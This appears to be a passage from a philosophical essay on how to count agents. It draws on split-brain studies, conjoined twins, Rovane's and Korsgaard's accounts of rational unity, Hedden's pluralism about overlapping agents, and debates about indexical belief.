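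Agents are hardest to count when two of them want the same thing. Kenton and colleagues consider a person and a robot that tries to satisfy her preferences, which it can learn about only by watching what she does. All their decisions serve one goal, so the algorithm assigns them to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and hope to correct it, perhaps by taking into account what each party can remember. Shoemaker's criterion groups states by whether they can combine. By that criterion the person and the robot are separate agents, because her knowledge of her own preferences cannot guide the robot until she does something that reveals them. The causal test is good evidence that a system contains an agent, but it can miscount agents because it groups decisions by the goal they serve.

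### Two hemispheres

In the 1960s the neuroscientist Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga studied split-brain patients, whose mental states seemed unable to combine in this way. Surgeons had cut these patients' corpus callosum, a band of about 250 million fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Whatever appears to the left of the point a person is looking at goes first to the right hemisphere, which also controls the left hand. The left hemisphere does the same for the right side and, in most people, also controls speech.

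*Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reviews early experiments in which patients could easily name an object in the right hand or a picture on the right. With things on the left, they behaved like the man who picked out a hat while denying that he had seen anything. A patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but had no idea why. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes another demonstration, in which the word "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports seeing "dog" and draws a fire with the left hand, but never says "hot dog" or draws one.

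On Shoemaker's criterion, the patient's failure to combine "hot" and "dog" is stronger evidence of two agents than the denials are. A single person may be unable to say what she saw, but if she has taken in both words, we expect her to be able to combine them.

Other results are more ambiguous. MacKay and MacKay flashed a digit on Joe's left and asked him to guess it aloud, while his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower. He guessed correctly. This looks like a conversation between two agents, but de Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may have known the digit all along and needed help only in finding the word.

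Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients behave normally, and they report feeling no different after the operation. De Haan and colleagues think that a conscious right hemisphere would probably have made itself known. This argument is not very strong, because two agents with the same body, surroundings and history would usually want the same things and so would rarely conflict.

Later experiments are a more serious problem for the idea that there are two agents. Patients can report, aloud or with either hand, whether a light flashed anywhere in view, and where. When patients in the earlier experiments said they had seen nothing, they may have meant that they couldn't identify what they saw. Most can't judge whether two shapes on opposite sides are the same, but they can judge whether two lines on opposite sides would meet if extended.

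In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported a result that reopened the debate over whether a split-brain patient is one conscious agent or two. As de Haan and colleagues describe it, the patient was better at matching one picture to another when the picture was on the left, and better at matching a picture to a word when it was on the right, but it made no difference whether the patient answered aloud, with the left hand or with the right. In a symposium abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), de Haan summarised extensive work with two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. They recognised things throughout the visual field at well above chance, however they responded, including on trials where they were highly confident. He concludes that the operation divides perception without necessarily creating two conscious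 agents. Pinto, Villa and colleagues likewise hold, in *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), that automatic processes are split while conscious ones remain unified.

Disconnected hemispheres might produce such unified answers in several ways, and on the causal-system view it matters which is right. Surgeons leave deeper connections intact, including those through the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives visual information from both sides. If these connections carry enough of what each hemisphere perceives to the other, the states on the two sides interact directly, which favours one agent. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side of the body, so two agents might each be able to move either hand. Or the hemispheres may exchange information through tiny movements of the eyes or face, known as cross-cueing, which is closer to two agents signalling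 to each other. All of these mechanisms could produce the same answers, so someone who counts agents by the best explanation of outward behaviour might find one agent in every case.

Elizabeth Schechter, a philosopher who co-wrote the 2020 review, argues in her book *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* that a split-brain patient has two minds and contains two agents but is one person. States within a hemisphere combine directly, while states in different hemispheres affect one another largely through what the body does and senses, somewhat as your states and mine do. But neither agent thinks of itself as distinct from the other. Both use "I" for the whole human being, and she thinks this kind of self-awareness determines how many persons there are. De Haan and colleagues also credit her and Michael Lockwood with suggesting that the two agents may share some but not all of their experiences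 and decisions.

Tim Bayne, also a co-author of the review, has proposed instead that there is one stream of consciousness, which switches between the hemispheres. Others think there is one agent whose experience is poorly integrated, like a film whose sound and picture are out of step. Thomas Nagel and John Perry considered whether the number of agents might not be a whole number. Schechter's account has the advantage of explaining both the laboratory results and the patients' ordinary sense of being one person. Its main weakness is that it relies on the two sides interacting mainly through the body, a claim that stronger connections deep in the brain would undermine.

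De Haan and colleagues suggest an experiment that would address this more directly. The patient would freely choose one of four options and imagine something different depending on the choice, and a brain scanner would show which option each hemisphere had chosen. If the hemispheres were two agents choosing independently, their choices should often differ. Agreement would be harder to interpret, since a shared habit might lead two agents to the same choice.

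### When surgeons leave some of the fibres

In recent work with patients in Germany, Bekir and colleagues tested three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and one, known as BT, who still had about a centimetre of the splenium, its rear end. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, reports that BT's surgeon had meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped because an artery was becoming congested.

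Each task had an easy version, which one hemisphere could do alone, and a version that required information to pass between the hemispheres. For example, a patient might feel a touch on one finger and then have to show the place on the same hand or on the other. The table gives the number of correct answers out of the total trials.

| Task | BT (partial cut) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
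| Show a touch on the same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Show a touch on the other hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Name an object in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |
| Count fingers seen on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | not tested |
| Count fingers seen on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | not tested |

BT showed no sign of disconnection on any task, although Bekir and colleagues had expected him to pass information about vision and little else, because anatomists associate the splenium with vision. The other three all showed signs of disconnection, most clearly TJ. She insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand when it held an object, although she could accurately locate touches on that hand with the same hand. Her left hand made the correct gesture in response to 4 of 12 spoken instructions, but it copied the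 experimenter's gestures correctly all 9 times.

Some of these tests had too few trials to show much. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, which counts as a failure only because it is just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.058, against a chance rate of one in five). TJ's score of 4 out of 30 is much stronger evidence of failure, since she would have got seven or eight right by guessing.

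Bekir and colleagues conclude that there is no behavioural sign of the unified control that Pinto's group reported, and suspect that cross-cueing explains the earlier results. In the 2026 symposium, Michael Miller added that some of the German patients had done a computerised version of Pinto's 2017 task with eye tracking, and they also showed no sign of unified control. Time since surgery may also matter. Bekir's three patients with complete cuts had surgery 6 to 34 months before testing, whereas patients in the older literature had often had many years to learn to compensate for the damage. BT had had about six years to recover, so we can't tell how much of his recovery was due to the remaining fibres and how much to time. The fibres probably made some difference, because all four patients had the same deeper connections and only BT showed full integration.

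Brain scans provide similar evidence. Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely synchronised after partial cuts but not after complete ones. But brain activity can synchronise without interaction, as it may when two strangers watch the same film. In a study listed by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, the same group showed a film to eight patients, six with complete cuts and two with partial ones. Some networks for sensation and movement had seemed to remain integrated after a complete cut, and the researchers wanted to see whether shared input could produce that appearance.

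Christof Koch drew a bolder conclusion from the German results. He defends integrated information theory, according to which a conscious mind exists wherever a measure of integration called Φ reaches a local maximum. As a surgeon cuts the corpus callosum, Φ for the two hemispheres together falls. Koch says one mind becomes two when cutting a few more fibres takes it below Φ for one hemisphere alone. BT's case is consistent with this, but also with any theory on which unity requires some minimum of connection. Nobody can yet calculate Φ for a human brain, and Miller himself leaves open whether unity is all or nothing.

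### How much interaction is enough

A person with a healthy brain can also have beliefs that they don't consider together. David Lewis gave an example from his own life in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. He explained that his beliefs had been in fragments, with different ones guiding him in different situations and never all at once. When he put them together, he concluded that both ran from north-east to south-west.

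Shoemaker's criterion concerns what states are disposed to do, which makes it better than one that requires them to have actually interacted. Lewis's beliefs about the street and the railway had not interacted, so the stricter criterion would count him as two agents until he corrected his geography, which nobody believes. A question about where the street and the railway crossed would have been enough to bring those beliefs together. A split-brain patient, by contrast, can look at two shapes with full attention and still be unable to compare them.

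But a prompt can help the split-brain patient too. If she says aloud what she sees on the right, both hemispheres hear it. The information leaves the brain and comes back through the ears, but that alone doesn't show that two agents are communicating. Lewis might have corrected his own mistake by drawing a map and looking at it, and people with poor memories depend on notes to themselves.

It seems better to compare the amount of interaction within and between groups of states. Lewis's fragments shared nearly everything, including his memories, his plans for the day and his knowledge of English, and differed only on a few compass directions. In a patient with a complete cut, there is far more interaction within each hemisphere than between them. The comparison therefore counts Lewis as one agent, as expected, and supports counting two in TJ's case. It doesn't settle how large the difference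 has to be, and there may be no definite answer for some patients.

It is also hard to tell where one agent stops, because one state can interact with two others that don't interact with each other. Lewis's belief that the street and the railway were parallel belonged to both fragments, and some states, such as a mood, may still influence both hemispheres after a complete cut. If any chain of interactions makes a single agent, one shared mood would unite two hemispheres however little else passed between them. If we reject that, we have to allow that a single mental state can belong to two agents at once.

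## Rational unity as the boundary of an agent, and the case for overlapping agents

If one mental state can belong to two agents, we can't find where an agent ends just by tracing which states interact. We might instead ask which attitudes an agent has to reconcile with one another. If Ana notices that two of her own beliefs conflict, she has to give up at least one of them, but if one of her beliefs conflicts with one of Ben's, she may either reconsider hers or decide that he is wrong.

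### A commitment to consistency

Carol Rovane uses this difference to mark the boundary of an agent. *The Bounds of Agency* (Rovane 1997) argues that a person exists where there is a commitment to achieve overall rational unity within a rational point of view. A rational point of view is roughly the body of beliefs and goals that someone reasons from. Achieving overall rational unity would require removing every contradiction, accepting whatever follows from one's beliefs, ranking one's preferences consistently and acting on what all of this supports.

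Nobody achieves full rational unity, and on Rovane's view an agent only has to be committed to it. That commitment shows in how the agent responds on discovering a conflict. David Lewis revised his inconsistent beliefs about the street and the railway once he considered them together, so they had fallen under one commitment all along and the mistake was his own.

Rovane uses "person" to mean a reflective agent. She argues in *Rationality and persons* (2004) that rationality has one overarching requirement for persons, to achieve overall rational unity within themselves. This requirement can't be used to count all agents. A mouse that changes direction when the ice gets more slippery passes the causal test for agency, but it presumably has no view about whether its beliefs ought to fit together, so we need another way to count mice.

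According to Metapsychology's review of *The Bounds of Agency*, Rovane keeps Locke's distinction between persons and human beings but replaces consciousness with normative commitments to "unifying projects". Such a project could take up a whole human life, part of one, or parts of several.

Suppose Ana writes a nursery's defence of a pesticide by day and campaigns against the same pesticide in the evenings. If she feels bound to reconcile the two when she notices the clash, she is one agent. But if each project has its own evidence and its own ranking of aims, and no conclusion reached in one ever counts as a reason in the other, Rovane's view allows two agents within one human being. Unlike Locke's day-man and night-man, each could remember everything the other did. Ana, Ben and Carla could also form a single agent if they pooled all their evidence and aims and reasoned from the whole pool.

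Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, adds that rational unity is "never a metaphysical given but always a product of effort and will". This applies to an ordinary human-sized agent as much as to a group, but it is less clear whose effort unifies the human-sized agent. People who form a group are already agents and can do the work, whereas a newborn child has no earlier agent to unify it. Rovane could answer that the commitment and the agent develop together, as adults ask the child for reasons and hold her to what she says. That is plausible, but it means that training the child never chose does much of the unifying, and effort and will do only some of it.

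### When a group takes over its members' thoughts

List and Pettit think that some groups are agents and that their human members are agents too. Rovane argues that this combination is unstable. When people achieve rational unity as a group, some of each member's thoughts proceed from the group's point of view, and the rest proceed from the point of view of an agent somewhat smaller than a human being. So the members' lives tend to become more fragmented as the group becomes more unified. If the group took over all their thinking, it would be one agent with several bodies and no smaller agents inside it.

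The garden committee, which follows its majority judgements about the soil and the money, shows why someone might accept this. Ben thinks the money is short, so when he reasons from his own beliefs, he concludes that the committee shouldn't plant. When he reasons for the committee, he has to start from its judgement that there is enough money, and he concludes that it should. A single agent committed to reconciling everything in its point of view can't accept both conclusions. If the two lines of reasoning belong to different agents, neither agent has contradicted itself.

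But Ben need not believe what he accepts for the committee's purposes. A barrister can build a case on her client's innocence while privately thinking him guilty, and we still count her as one agent. Ben may likewise believe that the money is short but follow a policy of reasoning from the majority's judgement at meetings. He would then be one agent with a slightly complicated set of commitments.

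Rovane's argument works better for a group whose members have stopped keeping views of their own. Even then, Roelofs can argue that the members remain agents. A member who takes up the group's aims wholeheartedly may do so because she finds them worth having, and she might withdraw if she came to think otherwise. If she can still ask herself whether to withdraw, she does at least some deliberating that is hers alone. She would be displaced as an agent only if she lost that ability too, and few committees or marriages require this.

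### One body to act with

Christine Korsgaard argues that a person's unity comes from the need to act. She made this argument in "Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency" (1989), a reply to Derek Parfit, who held that a person's existence involves nothing beyond a body and a series of connected physical and mental events. Korsgaard thought Parfit should have looked for unity in what a person has to do, rather than among experiences.

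Suppose Ana wants to plant roses this afternoon and also wants to sleep. She has only one body, so she can't do both. If she deliberates, she treats both desires as considerations for a choice that is hers to make, rather than waiting to see which is stronger. Korsgaard thought anyone who has to decide must take this standpoint, and that doing so doesn't require a further self behind the desires. On her view, the decider is one agent because one body has to carry out the decision. Korsgaard compared this with the citizens of a state, who become a single agent when they adopt a way of resolving their conflicts and deciding together.

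In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she described a student named Jeremy who lacks such unity and so hardly does anything, though each impulse moves him for a while. He sits down to study for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. A book in a shop window draws him in, then a friend invites him for a beer. The noise of the bar gives him a headache, and he goes home in too much pain to study, without having bought the book or drunk the beer.

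A need for coordinated movement doesn't always produce one agent, though. Two people in a canoe have to coordinate their paddling, but they can do it by bargaining or taking turns, and they remain two agents. Abigail and Brittany Hensel are conjoined twins with two heads above a single torso, and each controls one side of the body. They have learned to walk and drive a car together, and nearly everyone counts them as two agents, even though they can't separate as the canoeists can.

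Whether there is one agent or two, then, depends on how a conflict gets settled. When Ana chooses between planting and sleeping, she doesn't have to treat the two desires fairly and may simply discard one. If the twins disagree about where to walk, either can reasonably complain if her sister always gets her way. This reading brings Korsgaard close to Rovane, since both make unity depend on deliberating from a single point of view. They differ about what makes such deliberation necessary. Korsgaard begins with the single body, while Rovane thinks any project that demands enough joint reasoning is sufficient.

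### The alternating gardener, the Hogan twins and Cerberus

Hedden's *Rationality and Synchronic Identity* relies on cases where it is unclear how many agents there are. In one kind of case, a human being has two personalities that alternate daily. In Olson's version, one is active on even days and the other on odd days, with the change at midnight. He chose it over Jekyll and Hyde and the famous clinical cases because it is duller, and so less likely to mislead.

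Krista and Tatiana Hogan are Canadian twins joined at the head. A thin band of neural tissue connects one girl's thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the other's. Susan Dominus reported in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2011 that Krista liked ketchup and Tatiana didn't, and that Tatiana would try to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. This suggests that some sensation passes between them, though we can't tell from an anecdote whether the girls shared one sensation or had two similar ones.

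Imagine Cerberus, the dog that guards the Greek underworld, with two heads instead of three. The left head sees that the gate is shut. The right head can't see the gate, but it feels a draught and concludes that the gate is open. Does Cerberus have contradictory beliefs, or are the heads two agents that disagree?

If we count agents by counting organisms, Cerberus is one agent who has contradicted himself, even though each head has responded sensibly to its evidence and it is hard to see whom to blame. The same is true of the alternating gardener if the odd-day personality thinks that the roses are diseased while the dormant even-day personality thinks that they are healthy. Olson argues that there could never be two people in such a case, provided that people are material things. Both personalities depend on the same brain and body, so nothing would make one part of the matter belong to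 the first person and another part to the second. This is a serious argument about how many people there are, but it doesn't follow that we should criticise the two personalities for a contradiction that neither could discover.

A psychological criterion like Shoemaker's handles Cerberus better. If the heads' beliefs can't combine, there are two agents who merely disagree. The criterion has more trouble with the Hogan twins, whose states seem to interact across the bridge to some extent. Suppose surgeons could thicken the bridge one fibre at a time. If there were a sharp threshold between two agents and one, adding a single fibre would turn a disagreement between two sensible agents into one agent's contradiction, even though what either girl could notice or work out had hardly changed.

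An agent's conception of itself may suggest how far it extends, but doesn't settle the matter, because people can be wrong about themselves. Dominus wrote that she never heard either Hogan girl say "we", which is suggestive. But a man with a delusion may insist that he and his brother are one person when they are two. Schechter, in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, finds two agents in a split-brain patient, although both use "I" for the whole human being. That finding would be wrong if self-conception determined an agent's boundary. Applying the criterion also requires knowing which thoughts count as one agent's conception of itself, so it assumes much of what it is supposed to explain.

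### Every collection an agent

Hedden rejects possible criteria for what makes something a single agent at a given time, and concludes that there are vastly more agents than we might have thought. On this view, when we find one organism, two clusters of beliefs and a larger system that contains both, all of them are real agents, so we don't have to choose among them.

In an earlier abstract for a talk, Hedden (2017) called his view conventionalist, meaning that our purposes, not underlying metaphysical facts, determine whether to treat a case as containing one agent or several. In the published paper, he instead defends a pluralism on which the many agents exist whatever we decide, and our purposes only select the ones worth attending to. This is an improvement, because if our decisions made it the case that there were agents, we could hardly have been agents before we made any.

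Hedden compares pluralism with mereological universalism, the view that any things whatever make up a further thing. According to universalists, there is an object composed of the Eiffel Tower and your left shoe, and we have no word for it only because it is useless to us. The corresponding principle for agents would be:

For every non-empty set *S* of mental states that exist at time *t*, there is an agent whose mental states at *t* are exactly the members of *S*.

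A person with *n* mental states would then supply 2ⁿ − 1 agents, one for each non-empty set of those states, so someone with only ten would supply 1,023. Other agents would combine mental states from different people, such as Ana's love of roses and Ben's belief that the nursery is open.

One can accept many overlapping agents without accepting all of these. Ana's belief that Lisbon is in Portugal can't produce any behaviour alone, so it is hardly an agent. A restricted principle would require *S* to include at least one goal and beliefs that can combine with it to produce action. This rules out single beliefs and the mixture of Ana's desire with Ben's belief. It still leaves many overlapping agents inside Ana, since many smaller sets of her attitudes could guide some action. Hedden's comparison with "strange disconnected objects" suits the more generous principle better than this one.

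The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* lists overpopulating the world and drawing arbitrary lines among the drawbacks that solutions to puzzles about material objects nearly always have. Universalists accept an overpopulated world to avoid drawing arbitrary lines. David Lewis and Theodore Sider support universalism with an argument from vagueness. If some things made up a further object and others didn't, we could build a series of cases leading gradually from one sort to the other. A sharp cut-off in the series would be arbitrary, and a blurred one would make it indeterminate how many things exist. Sider argues that this number can't be indeterminate because we can state it using only the vocabulary of logic. So things either always make up a further object or never do.

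The argument is much weaker when applied to agents. "Agent" isn't a word of logic, so the number of agents could be vague even if the number of things isn't, just as the number of bald men can be vague in a room with exactly thirty men. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) defend a similar position about consciousness in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*. If they are right and the same holds for agents, someone who finds a sharp threshold absurd for the Hogan twins could say that the number of agents is indeterminate, without admitting any extra ones. But pluralism better explains why each way of counting the twins seems partly right.

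Pluralism alone also doesn't settle the rose garden case. A single gardener with one goal for both days and two gardeners with opposite tastes differ in which goals exist, as well as in how those goals are grouped. We can use pluralism to work out which agents there are once we know the mental states, but we still have to find out what those states are.

### What rational criticism is aimed at

Pluralism threatens to make rational criticism pointless. Suppose Ana has ten beliefs, and the only conflict among them is that she believes both *P* and not-*P*. Of the 1,023 non-empty sets of these beliefs, 256 contain both *P* and not-*P*, and the other 767 contain no contradiction. Under the unrestricted principle, there are therefore 767 consistent agents where Ana is, along with 256 that contradict themselves. If we tell Ana that she is being irrational, it is unclear which of these agents we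 are addressing.

A similar difficulty arises between people. Under the unrestricted principle, whenever Ana believes *P* and Ben believes not-*P*, some scattered agent believes both. Every disagreement therefore comes with an agent that violates the requirement of consistency, and making all of these agents consistent would require ending all disagreement.

Hedden gives the pragmatic answer that which agents it makes sense to attend to depends on our purposes in using language that evaluates rationality. The scattered agent made of Ana and Ben still breaks the rule, but we have no reason to care. One purpose is plainly to get people to correct their mistakes. When we point out Ana's contradiction to her, she can bring the two beliefs together and drop one, so it makes sense to address an agent that has both. Addressing the 767 agents that lack one or the other would achieve nothing.

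We can also pick out different agents in the same human being for different purposes. Suppose a court wants to know whether the alternating gardener's odd-day personality is a reliable witness to something it saw last Tuesday. The court should check the odd-day beliefs against one another and ignore the rest. A doctor deciding whether this human being can safely manage her own medicine has to consider both personalities, since each may think the other forgot yesterday's dose. It seems that the court could find a consistent agent and the doctor a very inconsistent one without either being mistaken.

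The answer also fits groups. If the garden committee also votes directly on whether to plant, a majority votes no. Under the committee's own rule, that conflicts with its judgements about the soil and the money, although each member's judgements are consistent. The nursery has good reason to criticise the committee for this because it wants to know whether to send the roses, while a researcher tallying opinions in the village has no such reason.

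The account works less well for someone deciding what to believe. Critics can choose which agent to assess according to their purposes, but Ana, who has just noticed her contradiction, wants to know whether she must do something about it. If that depends on which agent our purposes pick out, she may reasonably ask why our purposes matter. Consulting her own purposes hardly helps, because the overlapping agents she might be have different purposes, and she would need to know which of them she is to know which purposes are hers.

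This matters especially to Hedden. He rejects rational requirements that reach from one time-slice of a person to another, so for him all rational requirements apply to an agent at a single time. A politician could exploit any looseness in what counts as one agent by claiming that her beliefs as a minister and her beliefs as a private citizen belong to different agents. A pluralist has to agree that such agents exist. The pluralist can reply that her critics are interested in a larger agent, and often that reply is enough. But if the agent that suits her purposes differs from the one that suits her critics' purposes, the pluralist has no further fact to appeal to.

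Rovane's view fills this gap. If Ana is committed to reconciling *P* with not-*P*, she can tell from that commitment which agent's consistency should concern her. A pluralist can borrow this idea and say that, of the many agents present, rational criticism is useful mainly to those that deliberate under such a commitment. This pluralist doesn't need Rovane's claim that a group displaces its members, because Ben and the committee can overlap. But the critic's purposes then determine less than Hedden suggests.

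### Too many thinkers

A long-standing problem in metaphysics suggests that many of pluralism's rivals also imply more thinkers than we ordinarily count, which makes it harder to reject pluralism for doing so. Suppose Ana lost her left little finger in an accident. What remained would be a conscious being, but all of that matter was there before the accident, arranged in nearly the same way around the same working brain. If physical arrangement is enough for consciousness, everything in Ana except her finger seems to have been conscious already, and so there were at least two thinkers, Ana as a whole and Ana without the finger.

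The same reasoning applies to her head, and to her brain minus any single neuron. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so the reasoning implies that there are billions of thinkers. In *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, Cutter uses this to argue that physicalism, the view that everything about us is physical, is false. The argument is that there is exactly one conscious being where you are, but physicalism implies that there are many.

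Most philosophers would rather find a way to rule out the extra thinkers. Michael Burke resists the conclusion that the brain-containing parts of a person are thinkers in their own right. One way to rule them out is to say that a thinker can't be a large part of another thinker, much as a house minus one brick isn't a second house inside the first. Whether a thing thinks would then depend on what is attached to it. That seems odd for consciousness, since it is hard to see how attaching a finger could stop the rest of Ana from feeling anything. It is less odd for agency, because whether something is an agent in its own right may well depend on what it is part of, just as whether a piece of land is a country does.

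In a more relaxed response, David Lewis suggested that things which overlap almost completely are almost one thing, and that we count them as one for everyday purposes. If Ana and Ana-minus-a-finger have the same beliefs and do the same things, it makes no practical difference which of them we mean. This helps with fingers and neurons but not with most of Hedden's agents, because an agent with all of Ana's beliefs except *P* may differ from her on the point at issue.

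Whether an animal contains several subjects that could disagree is a more empirical question. In *Counting subjects*, Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) discuss the "multitudes view", that normal adults of some species each house more than one conscious subject. They use octopuses and split-brain patients to compare ways of assessing it. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, so researchers could look for signs that an arm perceives or chooses something independently. They could never find such signs for Ana-minus-a-finger, because it does whatever Ana does.

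Too many thinkers also make self-knowledge harder. If billions of beings in Ana's chair are thinking "I am a whole human being", nearly all of them are wrong, and she has no obvious way to tell that she isn't one of the mistaken ones. Noonan replies that "I" refers to the person, whichever of the overlapping things is doing the thinking. When Ana-minus-a-finger thinks "I am a whole human being", the thought is about Ana, and it is true. This protects her from error by letting "I" refer to something other than the thinker, so an agent's beliefs about "itself" could be about something else.

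Pluralism also raises a moral difficulty. Suppose Ana gives up cake for the sake of her health. A pluralist says that there is also an agent with her love of cake and most of her other attitudes but no concern for health. That agent goes without cake and gets nothing it wants in return. If every agent has interests that count morally, Ana's diet wrongs it. The pluralist can avoid this conclusion by denying that being an agent is enough for moral standing, which seems right for committees anyway. But the pluralist then needs some other way to determine which of the overlapping agents in Ana's case can be wronged.

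## Whether two agents can share every belief, goal and capacity

Ana and Ana-minus-a-finger agree about everything and share nearly all their matter, so we lose little by counting them as one agent. The two gardeners who take turns at the work are a harder case, because they have the same beliefs, goals and skills but separate bodies. If an agent is nothing more than its beliefs, goals and capacities, it is unclear why the gardeners should count as two agents.

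Write Π(x, t) for the profile of x at time t. The thesis that no two agents have the same profile is then that, for any agents x and y and any time t at which both exist,

Π(x, t) = Π(y, t) → x = y

The thesis that agents with the same beliefs, goals and capacities are one agent is stronger than the identity of indiscernibles, which applies only to things that match in every respect. Two agents alike in every respect would refute both, but the thesis alone could be refuted by two agents who shared every belief, goal and capacity and differed in height.

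Two agents share a belief, in this sense, when they believe the same thing. If Ana and Ben both believe that the soil is good, each has a separate mental state with the same content. If a profile listed the states themselves rather than their contents, agents in separate bodies would hardly ever have the same profile, and the thesis would be true of them for an uninteresting reason.

The thesis also has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, a profile includes indexical attitudes, which are beliefs and goals about oneself as oneself, such as "I am on the tall mountain". It also includes capacities tied to a place or a body, such as the ability to reach the nearest rose bed. On the strong reading, a profile excludes all of these, so less has to match for two agents to count as one. Any pair that refutes the weak reading therefore refutes the strong one too.

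Suppose the two gardeners are Ana and Ben. On day 3, both believe it is Ana's turn, both want Ana to plant, and both know how. On the strong reading they have the same profile, so the thesis implies that they are one agent, even though Ana is digging while Ben drinks tea. On the weak reading their profiles differ, because only Ana thinks "it is my turn". To test the weak reading, we need two agents who match more closely.

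### Duplicates in a symmetrical garden

In a 1952 dialogue, Max Black gave a counterexample to the identity of indiscernibles. He imagined a universe containing only two spheres of pure iron, each a mile across and exactly like the other. Anything we can say about one in general terms, such as that it is a certain distance from an iron sphere, is also true of the other. Yet there are two spheres. The character who defends the principle suggests that one sphere, *a*, has the property of being identical with *a*, which the other lacks. His opponent replies that we learn nothing from this about what *a* is like. The defender also cannot name one of the spheres, because nothing in that universe would single it out.

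We can replace the spheres with two gardeners who are exact duplicates. They work on opposite sides of a garden that is their whole universe and would look the same if rotated by 180 degrees. Each sees a woman just like herself across the roses. Each thinks "I am planting a rose, and so is she", wants to finish the row, and can reach the roses on her own side. Whatever happens on one side also happens on the other.

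Ian Hacking objected in 1975 that Black's description also fits a single sphere in a curved space, where a traveller who keeps going straight returns to where she started. Likewise, there might be only one gardener, who sees herself across the beds of a garden that loops back on itself. Robert Adams's 1979 argument starts with pairs that are almost alike. If one gardener had a blister on her thumb and the other didn't, there would plainly be two. It would be very odd if there could be two gardeners only as long as the blister lasted. So it seems possible for two agents to match completely, even if no two people ever have. An agent that divided into two copies would produce a close match without requiring such a strange universe.

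A defender of the weak reading could reply that the gardeners' indexical beliefs differ. When each thinks "I am planting a rose", her thought is about herself and not the other gardener. This may make the thesis true, but it doesn't help us count the gardeners, because we must already have established that there are two before we can say that their thoughts are about different people.

### Knowing everything except which one you are

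In "Attitudes *De Dicto* and *De Se*" (1979), David Lewis illustrated the importance of indexical beliefs by imagining two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is.

The gods in Lewis's story might differ in what they can do. We can remove that difference by giving both the same general ability to use whatever is within reach. We can also give both the same goal, that the god on the coldest mountain light a fire. Their profiles then match on the strong reading, but there are still two gods.

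Suppose each god now finds out where he is. Neither learns a new proposition, since they already knew them all, but one lights a fire and the other doesn't. A profile is supposed to contain what an agent's behaviour depends on, so this is a good reason to include indexical attitudes. Robert Stalnaker rejects Lewis's claim that the gods know every proposition. He thinks they can't tell their own world from one in which they have changed places. That changes what the gods are ignorant of, but they are still equally ignorant, so it doesn't rescue the strong reading.

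John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess, but he stopped to fix his own bag only when he thought "I am making a mess". In *On the Metaphysics of Belief*, Spencer (1998) similarly points out that what a woman does may depend on whether she thinks of someone as herself or as the woman in the mirror.

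The weak reading depends on whether two agents can have the same indexical belief. Perry described a madman called Heimson who thinks that he is David Hume. Lewis held that Heimson and Hume believe the same thing, because each ascribes to himself the property of being Hume, though only Hume is right. On this account, the duplicate gardeners also share all their indexical beliefs, so the weak reading is false. Gottlob Frege thought instead that each person is presented to himself in a way in which he is presented to nobody else. If so, nobody can have another person's first-person thoughts, and the weak reading is true of any agents who have such thoughts. Spencer accepts that different people can share an indexical belief, but argues that Perry's account is too permissive about what counts as sharing one.

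### Full agreement and different reasons

Valente (2025), in *Asymmetries between ‘you’ and ‘I’*, sides with Frege. His argument relies on pairs of agents he calls confidants. Confidants are ideally rational, and each knows that the other is. They have told each other everything they believe and want, and have revised their own attitudes in response. They therefore agree about everything they can describe without indexicals. Their indexical attitudes also correspond one to one, so whenever one thinks "I am tired", the other thinks "you are tired".

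Ann and Bill are confidants out walking when a bear goes for Ann. They have discussed this very situation and agreed that whoever the bear attacks should curl up and play dead while the other runs for help. So Ann curls up and Bill runs. Valente argues as follows:

1. Ideally rational agents who have all the same attitudes have the same reasons for acting.
2. Some confidants, such as Ann and Bill, have different reasons.
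3. If people could share first-person thoughts, confidants would have all the same attitudes.

It follows that people can't share first-person thoughts. Ann's thought "a bear is about to attack me" must differ from Bill's thought "a bear is about to attack you", or their attitudes couldn't explain why they act differently.

One might deny the first premise on the grounds that reasons also depend on what each person is able to do. Valente replies with a case in which only one of two people has a phone signal, so only he has reason to call the police. If the other person's phone regains its signal without either of them noticing, she can make the call, but her reasons haven't changed because she still thinks she can't. Reasons therefore seem to depend on what people believe about their capacities. This is a good reply about reasons, but a profile includes the capacities themselves. Two people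 could share every attitude and still have different profiles because only one of them has a working phone.

José Luis Bermúdez, who thinks that "you" and "I" can express the same thought, would question the second premise. He thinks we should classify actions partly by their goals, and Ann and Bill are both trying to save Ann. Valente answers that this leaves nothing in Ann's attitudes to explain why she curled up instead of running for help. Pointing out that Ann sees the bear's face and Bill its back isn't enough either, because we could put both of them in sensory deprivation chambers and tell them that disaster will follow unless Ann counts silently from 1 to 20 and Bill from 20 to 1.

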